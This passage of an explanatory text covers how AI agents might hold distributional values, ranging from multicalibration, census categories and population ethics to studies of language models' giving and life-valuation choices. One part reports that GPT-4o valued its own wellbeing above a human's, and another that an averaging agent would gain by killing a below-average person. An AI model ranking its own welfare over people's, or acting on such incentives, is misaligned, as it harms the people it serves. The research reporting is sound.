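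Multicalibration therefore tends to improve accuracy, while forcing error rates to be equal often reduces it. But finding the mismatched groups poses the same computational difficulty as searching for intersectional unfairness. Small groups still need enough data, and someone has to record the attributes that define the groups. Multicalibration also doesn't resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

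The gain from multicalibration may also be modest. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found that models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated for subgroups too. Post-processing helped most with models that were badly calibrated to begin with. Designers may therefore want to measure subgroup calibration errors before trying to correct them.

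### When the official categories change

These methods need someone to define the groups. For U.S. federal statistics, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) does this. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces how its categories have changed. The 1977 categories were four races and a separate ethnic category for Hispanic origin. People of mixed background were put in whichever category best matched how their community saw them. In 1997 OMB split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two and made people's own answers the preferred source. In 2024 it merged race and ethnicity into one question and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. According to NHPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* (2025), the 2024 revision also requires the government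 to stop automatically classifying people of that descent as white.

Agencies have been slow to adopt the 2024 categories. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the categories were still in effect but moved the final deadline to September 2029. In March 2026 it gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that the 2027 American Community Survey would go back to the 1997 categories, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

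In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) went further, proposing to restrict demographic questions on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind". The proposal would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 questionnaire. The public had filed nearly 150,000 comments by the November 2 deadline, most of them opposed, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The administration is due to send Congress its list of question topics by April 1, 2027.

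The bureau argues that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond, and that the bureau could get demographic data from government records and other surveys. But it hasn't explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people their race, as Contreras (2026) points out in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. Critics also object that the government, rather than respondents, would decide who belongs to which group.

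Even small changes to the census form can move many people from one racial group to another. The number of Americans recorded as belonging to two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. Anyone who compares a single-race group's average income in those two years is therefore partly comparing different people.

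Dropping race questions from the census would cause a different problem. A group's death rate is its number of deaths divided by its population, and *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports the concern that the denominators of birth, death and disease rates would become less reliable. Rates are also distorted when the census and death certificates use different categories. Suppose death certificates record 10,000 deaths among white people, and the census counts a million white people, including 50,000 of Middle Eastern descent. The death rate is 1%. If the census then counts those 50,000 separately but death certificates don't, the rate appears to rise to about 1.05%, even though the number of deaths is the same.

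### Households or people

Most income data describe households, so researchers have to decide how to turn household incomes into personal ones. Suppose one person lives alone on 20 and a family of four lives on 40. The family is richer if we compare total household incomes, and the Gini is 0.167. Dividing the family's income by four gives each member 10, less than the person living alone has, and the Gini is 0.133. A common compromise divides income by the square root of household size, because people who live together share rent and heating. Each family member then counts as having 20, the same as the person living alone, so the Gini is 0.

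The two European analyses adjust household income for household size differently. Milanovic divides it by the number of people, while Filauro and colleagues divide it by the square root of that number and leave out most pensioner households. Their inequality levels therefore can't be compared directly, although the trends agree.

All three methods hide inequality within households. If one partner controls 30 of a couple's 40 and the other 10, a household survey records two people with the same living standard. When the Theil index is split with households as the groups, such data capture inequality between households but omit inequality within them, so they can only understate the total. Haddad and Kanbur (1990) used data on what individual family members ate in the Philippines and concluded that the understatement was likely to be considerable. An agent that prioritizes the worst-off could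 miss many of them if its model treats every household as one unit.

### Holding the lines still

One way to avoid misleading regrouping is to keep the same members in each group throughout. Milanovic applies the EU's current membership to every year since 1993, so the admission of poorer countries can't affect the trend. But the figures for 1993 then describe a union that didn't exist, since 16 of the 27 countries had not yet joined. Following a fixed set of people has a similar limit. In a study of Americans born in 1950, nobody changes cohort, but the cohort gets older every year, so the study can't show how today's young adults are doing.

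Groups defined by rank avoid some of these problems. The least educated quarter of each birth cohort is always a quarter, however many people finish school. If people are ranked by income, reclassification can't raise the average incomes of both the top and bottom halves, because people only move between halves when incomes change. But the bottom quarter may contain very different people from one generation to the next. Rank also works badly with coarse data. If 12% of a cohort has no diploma and the next 40% has exactly a diploma, researchers can't tell from the records which graduates belong in the bottom quarter, so they have to make an assumption or report a range. And rank can't replace race or sex in a study of discrimination, because employers who discriminate on those grounds are responding to race or sex rather than to a person's percentile.

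A third option is to report results under several groupings, such as Europe by country and as a whole, or loan approvals by branch and overall. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the grouping. If it does, someone still has to decide which groupings matter. The best reasons for choosing a grouping come from facts outside the data, such as that a government is responsible for the people in the group or that other people treat its members differently.

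Keeping individual records lets an agent recalculate everything when those reasons change. With all six numbers, the agent could see that nobody's life had improved when the averages rose from 7 and 2 to 8.5 and 2.5. But records are only as detailed as the questions people were asked. If a form offered "white" and nothing more specific to someone whose parents came from Lebanon, no later calculation can recover the answer that person would have given in 2024.

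## What changes when the agent's view of who exists changes?

An agent can sort the same people into new categories, as a census does when it adds one. It can also discover people it didn't know about, learn more about the ones it knew, or change who exists by its own actions. Any of these can change which option is best according to a distributional value.

The first two are cases of what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. The agent's goal is defined in terms of its old model, but the agent has to plan with the new one.

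### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's proposal covers finite state models, in which the world is in one of a limited number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to another state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. To translate its goal, the agent looks for a map that assigns each state in the new model probabilities over the states in the old one. The value of a state in the new model is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities.

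To choose the map, the agent also needs a second map, from the old model to the new. It can then predict an action's result directly in the new model, or translate to the old model, predict there and translate back. A good pair of maps makes these two predictions agree as closely as possible. It does the same for predictions that start in the old model, and for the observations that each model predicts.

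De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

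De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and it matches states only by their role in the model's predictions. If Ann and Cara had the same role, the method couldn't tell which was which. That would be harmless for an anonymous value, but an agent checking whether a rule discriminates could put people in the wrong group.

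In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) instead has the designer write specifications, such as a description or picture of a person, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

An agent's values can easily survive some changes in its model of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people can keep their values through radical changes in physical theory because those values were never defined at the lowest level. An agent that learns that Ann is made of quantum fields can still record her welfare as 2. Learning that Ann has a neighbour is a different kind of change, because it adds a person to the model. The thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* argues that ontology identification covers several categories of problem, and that changes in a model's level of detail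 are one large category.

### The formula, the scope or the old verdicts

An egalitarian agent that knows only about Ann and Cara prefers giving them (6, 6) to giving them (4, 9), but learning about Ben, at 10, can reverse its preference. It could respond to the news in three ways:

- It could keep the formula and apply it to everyone it now knows about, which favours (4, 9).
- It could keep the original scope and go on scoring only Ann and Cara, which favours (6, 6).
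- It could keep the old verdict and adjust the formula to fit. Raising the constant in the penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 puts (6, 6) back in front, by 19.87 to 19.80.

De Blanc's method tends to keep the scope, because it translates every new state into states of the old model, which does not include Ben. Hibbard's method keeps the formula, as long as Ben matches the specification of a person.

Keeping the old verdict is the hardest response to justify, since the agent reached it without knowing a fact that matters under its own formula. Raising the constant to preserve that verdict would also make the agent give equality more weight in every other choice. Whether the agent should keep its original scope depends on why it scored only Ann and Cara. If it thought they were the only people, it should now include Ben. If it scored them because they are its patients and Ben isn't, his existence gives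 it no reason to change. Supporters of additive views avoid this choice when the new people are unaffected, because all three responses then give the same ranking.

### Two people are enough

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 5, and an agent can either raise each of them to 6 or leave them at 5 and add 100 new people at 6. Raising the ten gives an average of 6, and adding the 100 gives about 5.91, so an average utilitarian raises the ten.

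Now suppose there is also a background population of people who exist whichever option the agent chooses and whom the choice doesn't affect. Each has a welfare of 5.

| Background population | Average if the ten rise to 6 | Average if 100 people are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.909 |
| 1 | 5.909 | 5.901 |
| 2 | 5.833 | 5.893 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.00001 | 5.0001 |

With only two people in the background, the ranking has already reversed, and adding people raises the average more than helping the ten does. With a million, it raises the average about ten times as much.

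Tarsney and Thomas prove that this follows a general pattern. As the background grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view, on which each person contributes their welfare minus a fixed level c:

V = sum of (welfare − c)

The critical level c equals the average welfare of the background. To see why, let the background contain N people with average welfare c, and let an option produce n other people with total welfare T. The overall average exceeds c by

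(T + cN) / (n + N) − c = (T − cn) / (n + N)

The numerator, T − cn, is the option's score on the critical-level view. The denominator is the whole population, which is almost the same for every option when N is huge, so the ranking depends on the numerators. In the example, the score is 10 for raising the ten and 100 for adding people.

The proof also gives a threshold. Suppose the critical-level view prefers an option with n₁ people and a score of V₁ to one with n₂ people and a score of V₂. The averagist must agree once

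N > (n₁V₂ − n₂V₁) / (V₁ − V₂)

Here that is (110 × 10 − 10 × 100) / 90, or about 1.1. If the new people were at 5.5 instead of 6, the background would need more than 15 people.

The background population's welfare matters as much as its size. If the million people were at 7, adding 100 people at 6 would be worse than doing nothing, even though adding them to the original ten alone would raise the average.

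The theorem applies to finite populations and assumes that the background population's average welfare stays fixed as its size grows. When the critical-level view ranks two options equally, the theorem doesn't determine which one the averagist will prefer. A similar result covers variable value views, which multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises and then levels off. These views approach the same critical-level view, but no single threshold applies to all of them, because the function can level off at any population size, however large.

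### Why egalitarians start to look like prioritarians

If only Ann, Ben and Cara exist, the gap between Ann and Cara is one of three. If a million more people exist, it is one of about two million gaps that involve Ann or Cara. Nearly all the inequality that depends on Ann is then between her and the added people, and that part depends only on her own level. The same is true of Cara, so the penalty for inequality splits into a part for Ann and a part for Cara, as it would on an additive view.

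If everyone in the background is at 6, the egalitarian score with a constant of 0.3 approaches a sum in which each unit of welfare below 6 counts 1.6 and each unit above 6 counts 0.4. This is because raising Ann towards 6 narrows a million gaps, while raising Cara further above 6 widens them. Giving Ann and Cara (6, 6) then scores 12, and (4, 9) scores 10.

Tarsney and Thomas prove this for a broad class of views that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare. The penalty must vary smoothly with the share of people at each welfare level, and the background population must keep the same shares as it grows. If the original view also favours Pareto improvements and never counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as a loss, the additive view it approaches gives a unit of welfare at least as much weight when it goes to someone worse off. This additive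 view is prioritarian, or utilitarian if the weight is the same for everyone. Ranking populations by Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent also approaches an additive view of this kind. If the equivalent is calculated with square roots, that view adds up √w − √e, where w is a person's welfare and e is the background population's equivalent.

The prioritarian and the egalitarian agree on the rankings, but for different reasons. The prioritarian's weights don't depend on other people, while the egalitarian's change at 6 only because the background is at 6. If the background were at 10, every unit up to 10 would count 1.6, and (4, 9) would rank higher. The egalitarian therefore still needs to know how well off the background is.

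Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, a well-known view, doesn't fit the pattern. It gives the worst-off person the most weight and multiplies the weight by a constant factor below one at each step up the ranking. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and the background population is 1,200 people at welfare level 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks above everyone in the background and so has almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas find some of this view's implications crazy.

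### Can an agent ignore the distant and the dead?

Real background populations are large. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that around 100 billion humans have ever lived, more than ten times as many as are alive now. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even if each animal counts only in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background is about a thousand times the size of the living human population.

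They illustrate this for an averagist with a case in which ten billion living people, at welfare level 1, can make sacrifices to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would prevent 10¹⁷ future people at level 2 from existing. With no background population, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about 0.02 units of welfare from each living person. With a background of 10²⁰ lives at an average level of 0, cutting it by one in a billion is worth the same sacrifice.

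Many people think the dead can't matter to decisions such as whether to have a child. Philosophers have long objected to average utilitarianism by arguing that this choice shouldn't depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. An average utilitarian could respond by counting only lives that the agent's actions might still affect, a restriction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed.

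Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with identical values against each other. Suppose Dora and Eli are both averagists who ignore the past. Dora can create one person at 0, whose life will be over before Eli decides, or one person at −1, who will live later. Eli can then create three people at 5 or one at 6.

If Dora creates the person at 0, Eli ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 by Dora's count. If she creates the person at −1, Eli creates the three people at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. So Dora creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 for Dora and 5 for Eli.

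The restriction may not remove the background. Most choices have little effect on how many wild animals, or even people, will live at each welfare level over the next century. Those future lives count as background even if the choice changes which individuals exist, because an anonymous value depends only on the number of lives at each level.

A narrower scope is much easier to defend if it depends on relationships between people. Tarsney and colleagues consider an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. On this view, the welfare of a child's neighbours can bear on whether to have the child, but the welfare of ancient Egyptians can't. However, such relationships don't divide people into neat groups. Ann may trade with Ben, and Ben with Cara, while Ann and Cara have nothing to do with each other. An agent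 with this value would have to record both everyone's welfare and who is connected to whom.

### Not knowing how many people exist

The convergence results assume that the background population is certain to exist. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* shows that when the population's size is uncertain, an averagist who maximises expected value gives small populations far more weight than their probability alone would give them. This is because a given benefit raises the average more in a small population than in a large one.

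In the paper's main example, Ava thinks there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare, but gives a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the hypothesis that only she exists. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. Helping the others raises expected average welfare by about a trillionth of a unit. Helping herself raises it by about a billionth, almost all of it from the possibility that she is alone, so she should help herself if she wants to maximize expected average welfare.

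The problem also arises without solipsism. Suppose an averagist is 99% confident that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ beings with welfare, and thinks there is a 1% chance it will contain only 10²⁰. The same benefit matters 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe, so she should act almost entirely on the less likely hypothesis. Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't help, because 1% is not very small.

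### When a predictor finds the victim

An agent's model can also become more detailed without adding anyone. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 people will die, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being that person. The money that would prevent the death could instead save Zoe, who is not one of the 1,000, from losing a hand. Suppose also that losing a hand is a twentieth as bad as dying. A predictor then narrows down which of the 1,000 will die.

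| What the predictor shows | Expected deaths without help | Strongest claim in the group, as a share of a claim against certain death | Whom an ex ante contractualist helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.001 | Zoe |
| The victim is one of 100 people | 1 | 0.01 | Zoe |
| The victim is one of 10 people | 1 | 0.1 | The group |
| The victim is Ann | 1 | 1 | The group |

Ex ante contractualism discounts complaints by their probability, so the predictor makes Ann's claim 1,000 times as strong. The decision changes as her claim gets stronger, even though the expected number of deaths stays at one.

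Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principles can be used to argue that this is a defect. The agent knows in advance that a perfect predictor would identify somebody, and that the agent would then help that person, whoever it was. By their Principle of Full Information, it should already prefer to prevent the death. They also hold that someone who could easily and without sacrifice learn whom a medicine will harm ought to find out, and can't justify a choice to the person harmed by appealing to avoidable ignorance. But an ex ante contractualist agent has a reason to leave the predictor off. While nobody knows who will die, it thinks helping Zoe is right, and running the predictor will lead it to choose differently.

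An ex ante contractualist could try to assess everyone's prospects as they stood before the prediction, as Epstein and Segal proposed for coin tosses. That works for a toss because the loser did have a fair chance. But it works badly here, because a doctor who knew that Ann was going to die would have to treat her claim as a thousandth of a claim to be saved.

Steuwer's distinction between doomed and luckless victims avoids the reversal. Ann is doomed if something such as a gene has already determined that she will die, and in that case her claim was at full strength before anyone identified her. A luckless victim's death depends on a later random draw, so a predictor can't discover it beforehand.

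Better prediction does give everyone, utilitarians and contractualists alike, a reason to act differently when it creates new options. If the agent had to treat all 1,000 people before and can now treat only Ann, it can save her for a thousandth of the cost and perhaps help Zoe as well. Knowledge can also change the outcomes, since Ann may suffer from knowing that she is going to die. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for such effects and give the example of a boat race, which is more fun to watch if you don't know who will win.

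The change of decision looks like a defect in the ex ante view when the options and outcomes stay the same. Anyone who appeals to the Principle of Full Information to avoid this change still has to answer Francis and Karhu's objection about aspirin deliveries.

### Raising the average by removing people

Suppose ten people would each live for 60 years. Nine have a welfare of 6 every year and the tenth, Ann, has 3, so the yearly average is 5.7. If Ann dies at 30, the average among the living rises to 6. An agent that maximised this average would have a reason to kill her, or at least not to save her, even though her life is worth living. Grill, who defends the sum of cohort averages, objects to other average views for this reason.

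Egalitarian scores can create the same incentive. If Ann, Ben and Cara have welfare levels of 1, 6 and 10, the score with a constant of 0.3 is 13.4. Leaving Ann out of the calculation raises it to 14.8. The sum of square roots would fall instead, because each person with positive welfare adds to it.

One repair is to average welfare over whole lives and include the dead. The nine others have lifetime totals of 360, and Ann has 180 if she lives to 60 and 90 if she dies at 30. Her early death now lowers the average from 342 to 333, so the agent has no reason to kill her. But the average would have been 360 if she had never been born, so the agent still gains by preventing the births of people whose lives would be good but below average. Averaging can even favour adding a bad life over adding good ones. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding one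 person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5.

Another repair is to set the list of people in advance, for example as everyone alive today. The agent then can't improve the score by killing someone, because they stay on the list, and it gains nothing by preventing a birth. But it has no reason to care about anyone born later. It would be indifferent between creating a child with a wonderful life and creating one who would suffer constantly, as long as neither affected anyone on the list. Any list also goes out of date, and if the agent updates it by removing the dead, the incentive to kill returns.

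On a critical-level view, each person contributes their own welfare minus a critical level, c, so other people's welfare no longer affects whether someone's existence counts as a gain. The view must still count whole lives and include the dead, because otherwise removing anyone below c would raise the total.

The view's main drawback depends on the value of c. If c is zero, the view is total utilitarianism, which implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. For example, 1,001 people at 1 would be better than ten people at 100. If c is 2, the agent avoids this result but counts the birth of someone at 1 as a loss, even though that person's life is worth living. Enough such births would then be worse than a population in misery. After subtracting 2 from each person's welfare,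 ten people at −8 score −100, while 101 people at 1 score −101.

Averagism still has these problems when the background population is large, because the background's average then acts as the critical level. An average of 0 brings a version of the first problem, and a positive average brings a version of the second. Tarsney and Thomas note that average utilitarianism is in one respect worse than the additive views they consider, because it can produce both problems while each of those views produces only one. A large background also doesn't weaken the incentive to prevent births. If the background's average welfare is 5, preventing the birth of someone whose welfare would be 4 is worth about as much to the averagist as raising a living person's welfare by 1.

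Other people can exploit an agent whose values depend on who exists. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an averagist and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. To make us act like total utilitarians, the Andromedans could create a vast number of small animals with welfare close to 0 and send us proof. The average welfare of the background population would then be about 0, and we would start to act as they do. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong objection, because nearly every agent can be exploited somehow. But false evidence would work just as well if we believed it, so an averagist has to investigate reports about distant lives that a total utilitarian could safely ignore.

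## What distributional values do language models show?

Researchers infer the distributional values of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from the models' choices, much as psychologists do with people. They use this method because the models, unlike an averagist or egalitarian agent, have no formula that anyone can look up.

### Rokia or the statistics

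In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave 16 language models the $5 donation test that Small and colleagues had used on people. A model reads either a description of one child, such as Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl from Mali, or statistics about hunger in Africa. It can then give any whole number of dollars. Ten experiments on this theme produced 51,955 usable answers.

In the basic experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to an identified child and $3.79 in response to statistics. The difference is 0.22 standard deviations, written d = 0.22. Individual models varied far more than this average suggests:

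| Model | Identified child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base version | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave significantly more in response to statistics, so not all language models favour identified victims.

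The models' average effect is close to the published human one. Lee and Feeley found a correlation of 0.10 for single identified victims, which corresponds to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan reports the 0.10 as a d and concludes that the average effect is about twice as large in models as in people.

The lesson about the identified victim effect also worked differently on models than on people. In Small and colleagues' study, people who had read it gave the girl much less. The models gave the child as much as before but gave 18 cents less in response to statistics, which widened the gap from $0.36 to $0.54. The models could nearly always define the effect correctly when asked.

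### Thinking step by step

Another experiment told the models how to reason before they answered.

| Instruction | Identified child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

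Ordinary step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes leads to another, but hasn't yet checked the written reasoning for this pattern.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompts. The step-by-step instruction tells the model to consider how many people the money could help and how to use it most effectively. The text about Rokia says that the gift will change her life, while the statistical text doesn't say what $5 would achieve. A model that thinks about impact may therefore prefer Rokia for a reason unrelated to her being identified. The utilitarian instruction closed the gap mainly by raising gifts in response to statistics rather than by lowering gifts to the child.

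### Too many answers of $5

Two models gave $5 every time, and three more always gave $5 to the identified child. A ceiling like this can hide a difference, because a model that already gives $5 can't give more. It can also exaggerate d, which is the difference in dollars divided by the spread of the answers, because answers at the ceiling vary little. When told to think step by step, the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B gave the child $5 almost every time, and its d reached 6.37.

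Raiyan claims that training on human feedback amplifies the effect, mainly because d rises from 0.47 in the base version of Llama 3 70B to 1.38 in the trained version. But the gap in dollars rises only from $0.86 to $0.99. The trained model is more generous and its answers vary much less, and this lower variation accounts for most of the rise in d. The smaller pair of Llama models can't settle the question, because the trained one always gave $5 and the base one often gave answers that the software couldn't read. Raiyan accepts that such comparisons are only suggestive, since the two versions may differ in other ways.

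The basic experiment also changes the number of victims and the amount of detail together. A later experiment varied them separately, with one sick child or eight. The models gave $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight without details, and $3.60 and $3.59 with full descriptions. Describing the children raised gifts to the group at least as much as gifts to the single child, the opposite of what Kogut and Ritov found in people. This is better evidence that description matters, although the full descriptions also reveal how badly underweight the children are.

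If models really give more to Rokia because she is identified, they breach anonymity, since an anonymous distribution doesn't record whose life is known. Giving the same for eight children as for one ignores how many people are in need but doesn't favour anyone in particular, so it is a different fault. Raiyan also found that models gave $4.08 to a sick girl in Appalachia and $3.80 to one in Mali, even though the girl in Mali weighed less. That would breach anonymity too, but the difference came largely from one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

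### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested more directly whether models value lives equally, whoever they belong to. They described two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country and saving some number in another, and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. It could answer only A or B. They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 in each order, so that a bias toward answering A would cancel out.

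They then estimated a utility for each outcome. Their method treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted chances fit the observed choices. On a broad set of 500 outcomes, utilities fitted this way correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with about 50% for random answers.

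The last step fits a curve for each country to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Two groups are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life is worth ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Among the 11 countries, Nigerian lives ranked highest and American lives lowest.

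The ratio depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the model's utility responds to the number of lives. If a were 2 instead of 1, the same difference in b would make one Japanese life worth only about three American lives. On any such curve, going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 adds the same utility as going from 1 to 2. So a large ratio can come from a mild preference between countries combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives.

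If these rates held, they would clearly violate anonymity. So would another finding, that GPT-4o put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Part of the ranking by country could be compatible with anonymity, because a model might treat nationality as a clue to how well off someone is and give priority to people in poorer countries. But this can't explain a ten-to-one ratio between two rich countries.

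### Changing the question

The original question doesn't state that the people in the rejected option will die. A model could read it as asking which news is better rather than whom to save. In a rerun with the released code, the original wording gave a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When each option also stated that the other group would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

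Mazeika replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world, and that people die of terminal illnesses in every country. Mazeika also said that letting the models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to 1. In Raiyan's result, ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead made the models less even-handed. The results may differ because a model comparing two nationalities side by side can easily notice unequal treatment, whereas a model that reads only about Rokia has nothing to compare her with.

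Allowing a neutral answer made an even bigger difference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. This shows that GPT-4o often expresses a preference only when it has no neutral option. The study doesn't directly refute the ratios, because it averaged ratings and did not estimate how many lives from one country would outweigh a life from another.

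GPT-4o may still have some preference. A model with none should split its forced answers evenly or always pick the option in the same position, and either pattern would average out when the options are shown in both orders, but GPT-4o's answers didn't. This could matter if a hospital used such a model to decide which of two similar patients gets the last bed. But a tendency in breaking ties is poor evidence that the model would let ten people die to save one.

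In Mazeika and colleagues' own checks, GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, changes in spelling and punctuation, new labels for the options, and paraphrases of the question, so the ranking isn't random noise. But the checks all kept the forced choice, and a ranking of many different outcomes can barely change even if the ratio between two countries changes a lot.

The finding about self-interest may also depend on how the prompt refers to the model. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" well above the same years for an AI assistant of its own kind, but it may not have interpreted "you" as an AI.

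### Handing out work

A model can also reveal its values by running an allocation. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, put 20 language models in charge of assigning maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller models. There were 63 sequences of 50 tasks. The researchers treated each task as an opportunity to work, and therefore as a benefit to whoever received it. They scored the allocator as follows:

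score = (1 − Gini of tasks received) × return on investment

The return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. The cost rises with the length of the recipients' answers. The researchers also scored some simple rules for comparison.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose from those with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
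| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and the rules that optimized for only equality or only returns each beat all 20. Conversational skill did not predict the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first on a popular chatbot leaderboard, came 19th.

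Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the models created a lot of inequality for little gain in returns, which looks more like poor allocation than a preference for efficiency. In the paper's own comparison, an allocator that only maximised returns could have reached 122, but no model got above 70. Grok 4 did worse on both equality and returns than the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest a likely cause: several weak models relied more on recipients' initial ratings than on their actual results. The allocators also saw only the three most recent rounds, which probably made it harder to learn who was doing well.

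The score also rests on strong assumptions. It multiplies equality by efficiency, much as the welfare function behind the Gini multiplies average income by 1 − Gini, but it measures equality in tasks and efficiency in correct answers per unit of cost. Doubling the return therefore makes up for halving the equality term. Shi and colleagues chose a product so that an allocator couldn't do well by sacrificing one goal to the other, yet the returns-only rule, with a Gini of 0.75, outscored every model.

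The score also assumes that work is good for the recipient and that everyone has an equal claim to it, whatever their ability. Someone who thinks jobs should go to those who do them best, or that the worst-off should come first, could rank the 20 models quite differently. These disagreements are not about anonymity, since the Gini ignores who gets the tasks, and an allocator can favour capable recipients regardless of their identity.

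### Stable values or answers to a question?

A stable value shouldn't depend on a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. But some of the models Raiyan tested reversed direction on the same question when the temperature changed. GPT-5.2 favoured the identified child at a temperature of 0 (d = 0.44) and the statistics at 0.7 (d = −1.57). GPT-OSS-120B went the other way, from −0.39 to 2.64.

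The same breakdown casts doubt on the size of the average effect. It gives a d of 0.24 at a temperature of 0 and 0.10 at 0.7, the temperature used in most trials, and its average donations don't match those in the main results. Nearly every model's average is also a multiple of 20 cents, which is what one fixed answer to each of five wordings would produce. If that is the reason, we learn little more from a hundred of a model's answers than from five.

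Allocations are just as easy to shift. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for inequality raised its score from 0.49 to about 0.72 and reduced its returns. Appeals to fairness had much less effect than threats or offers of reward.

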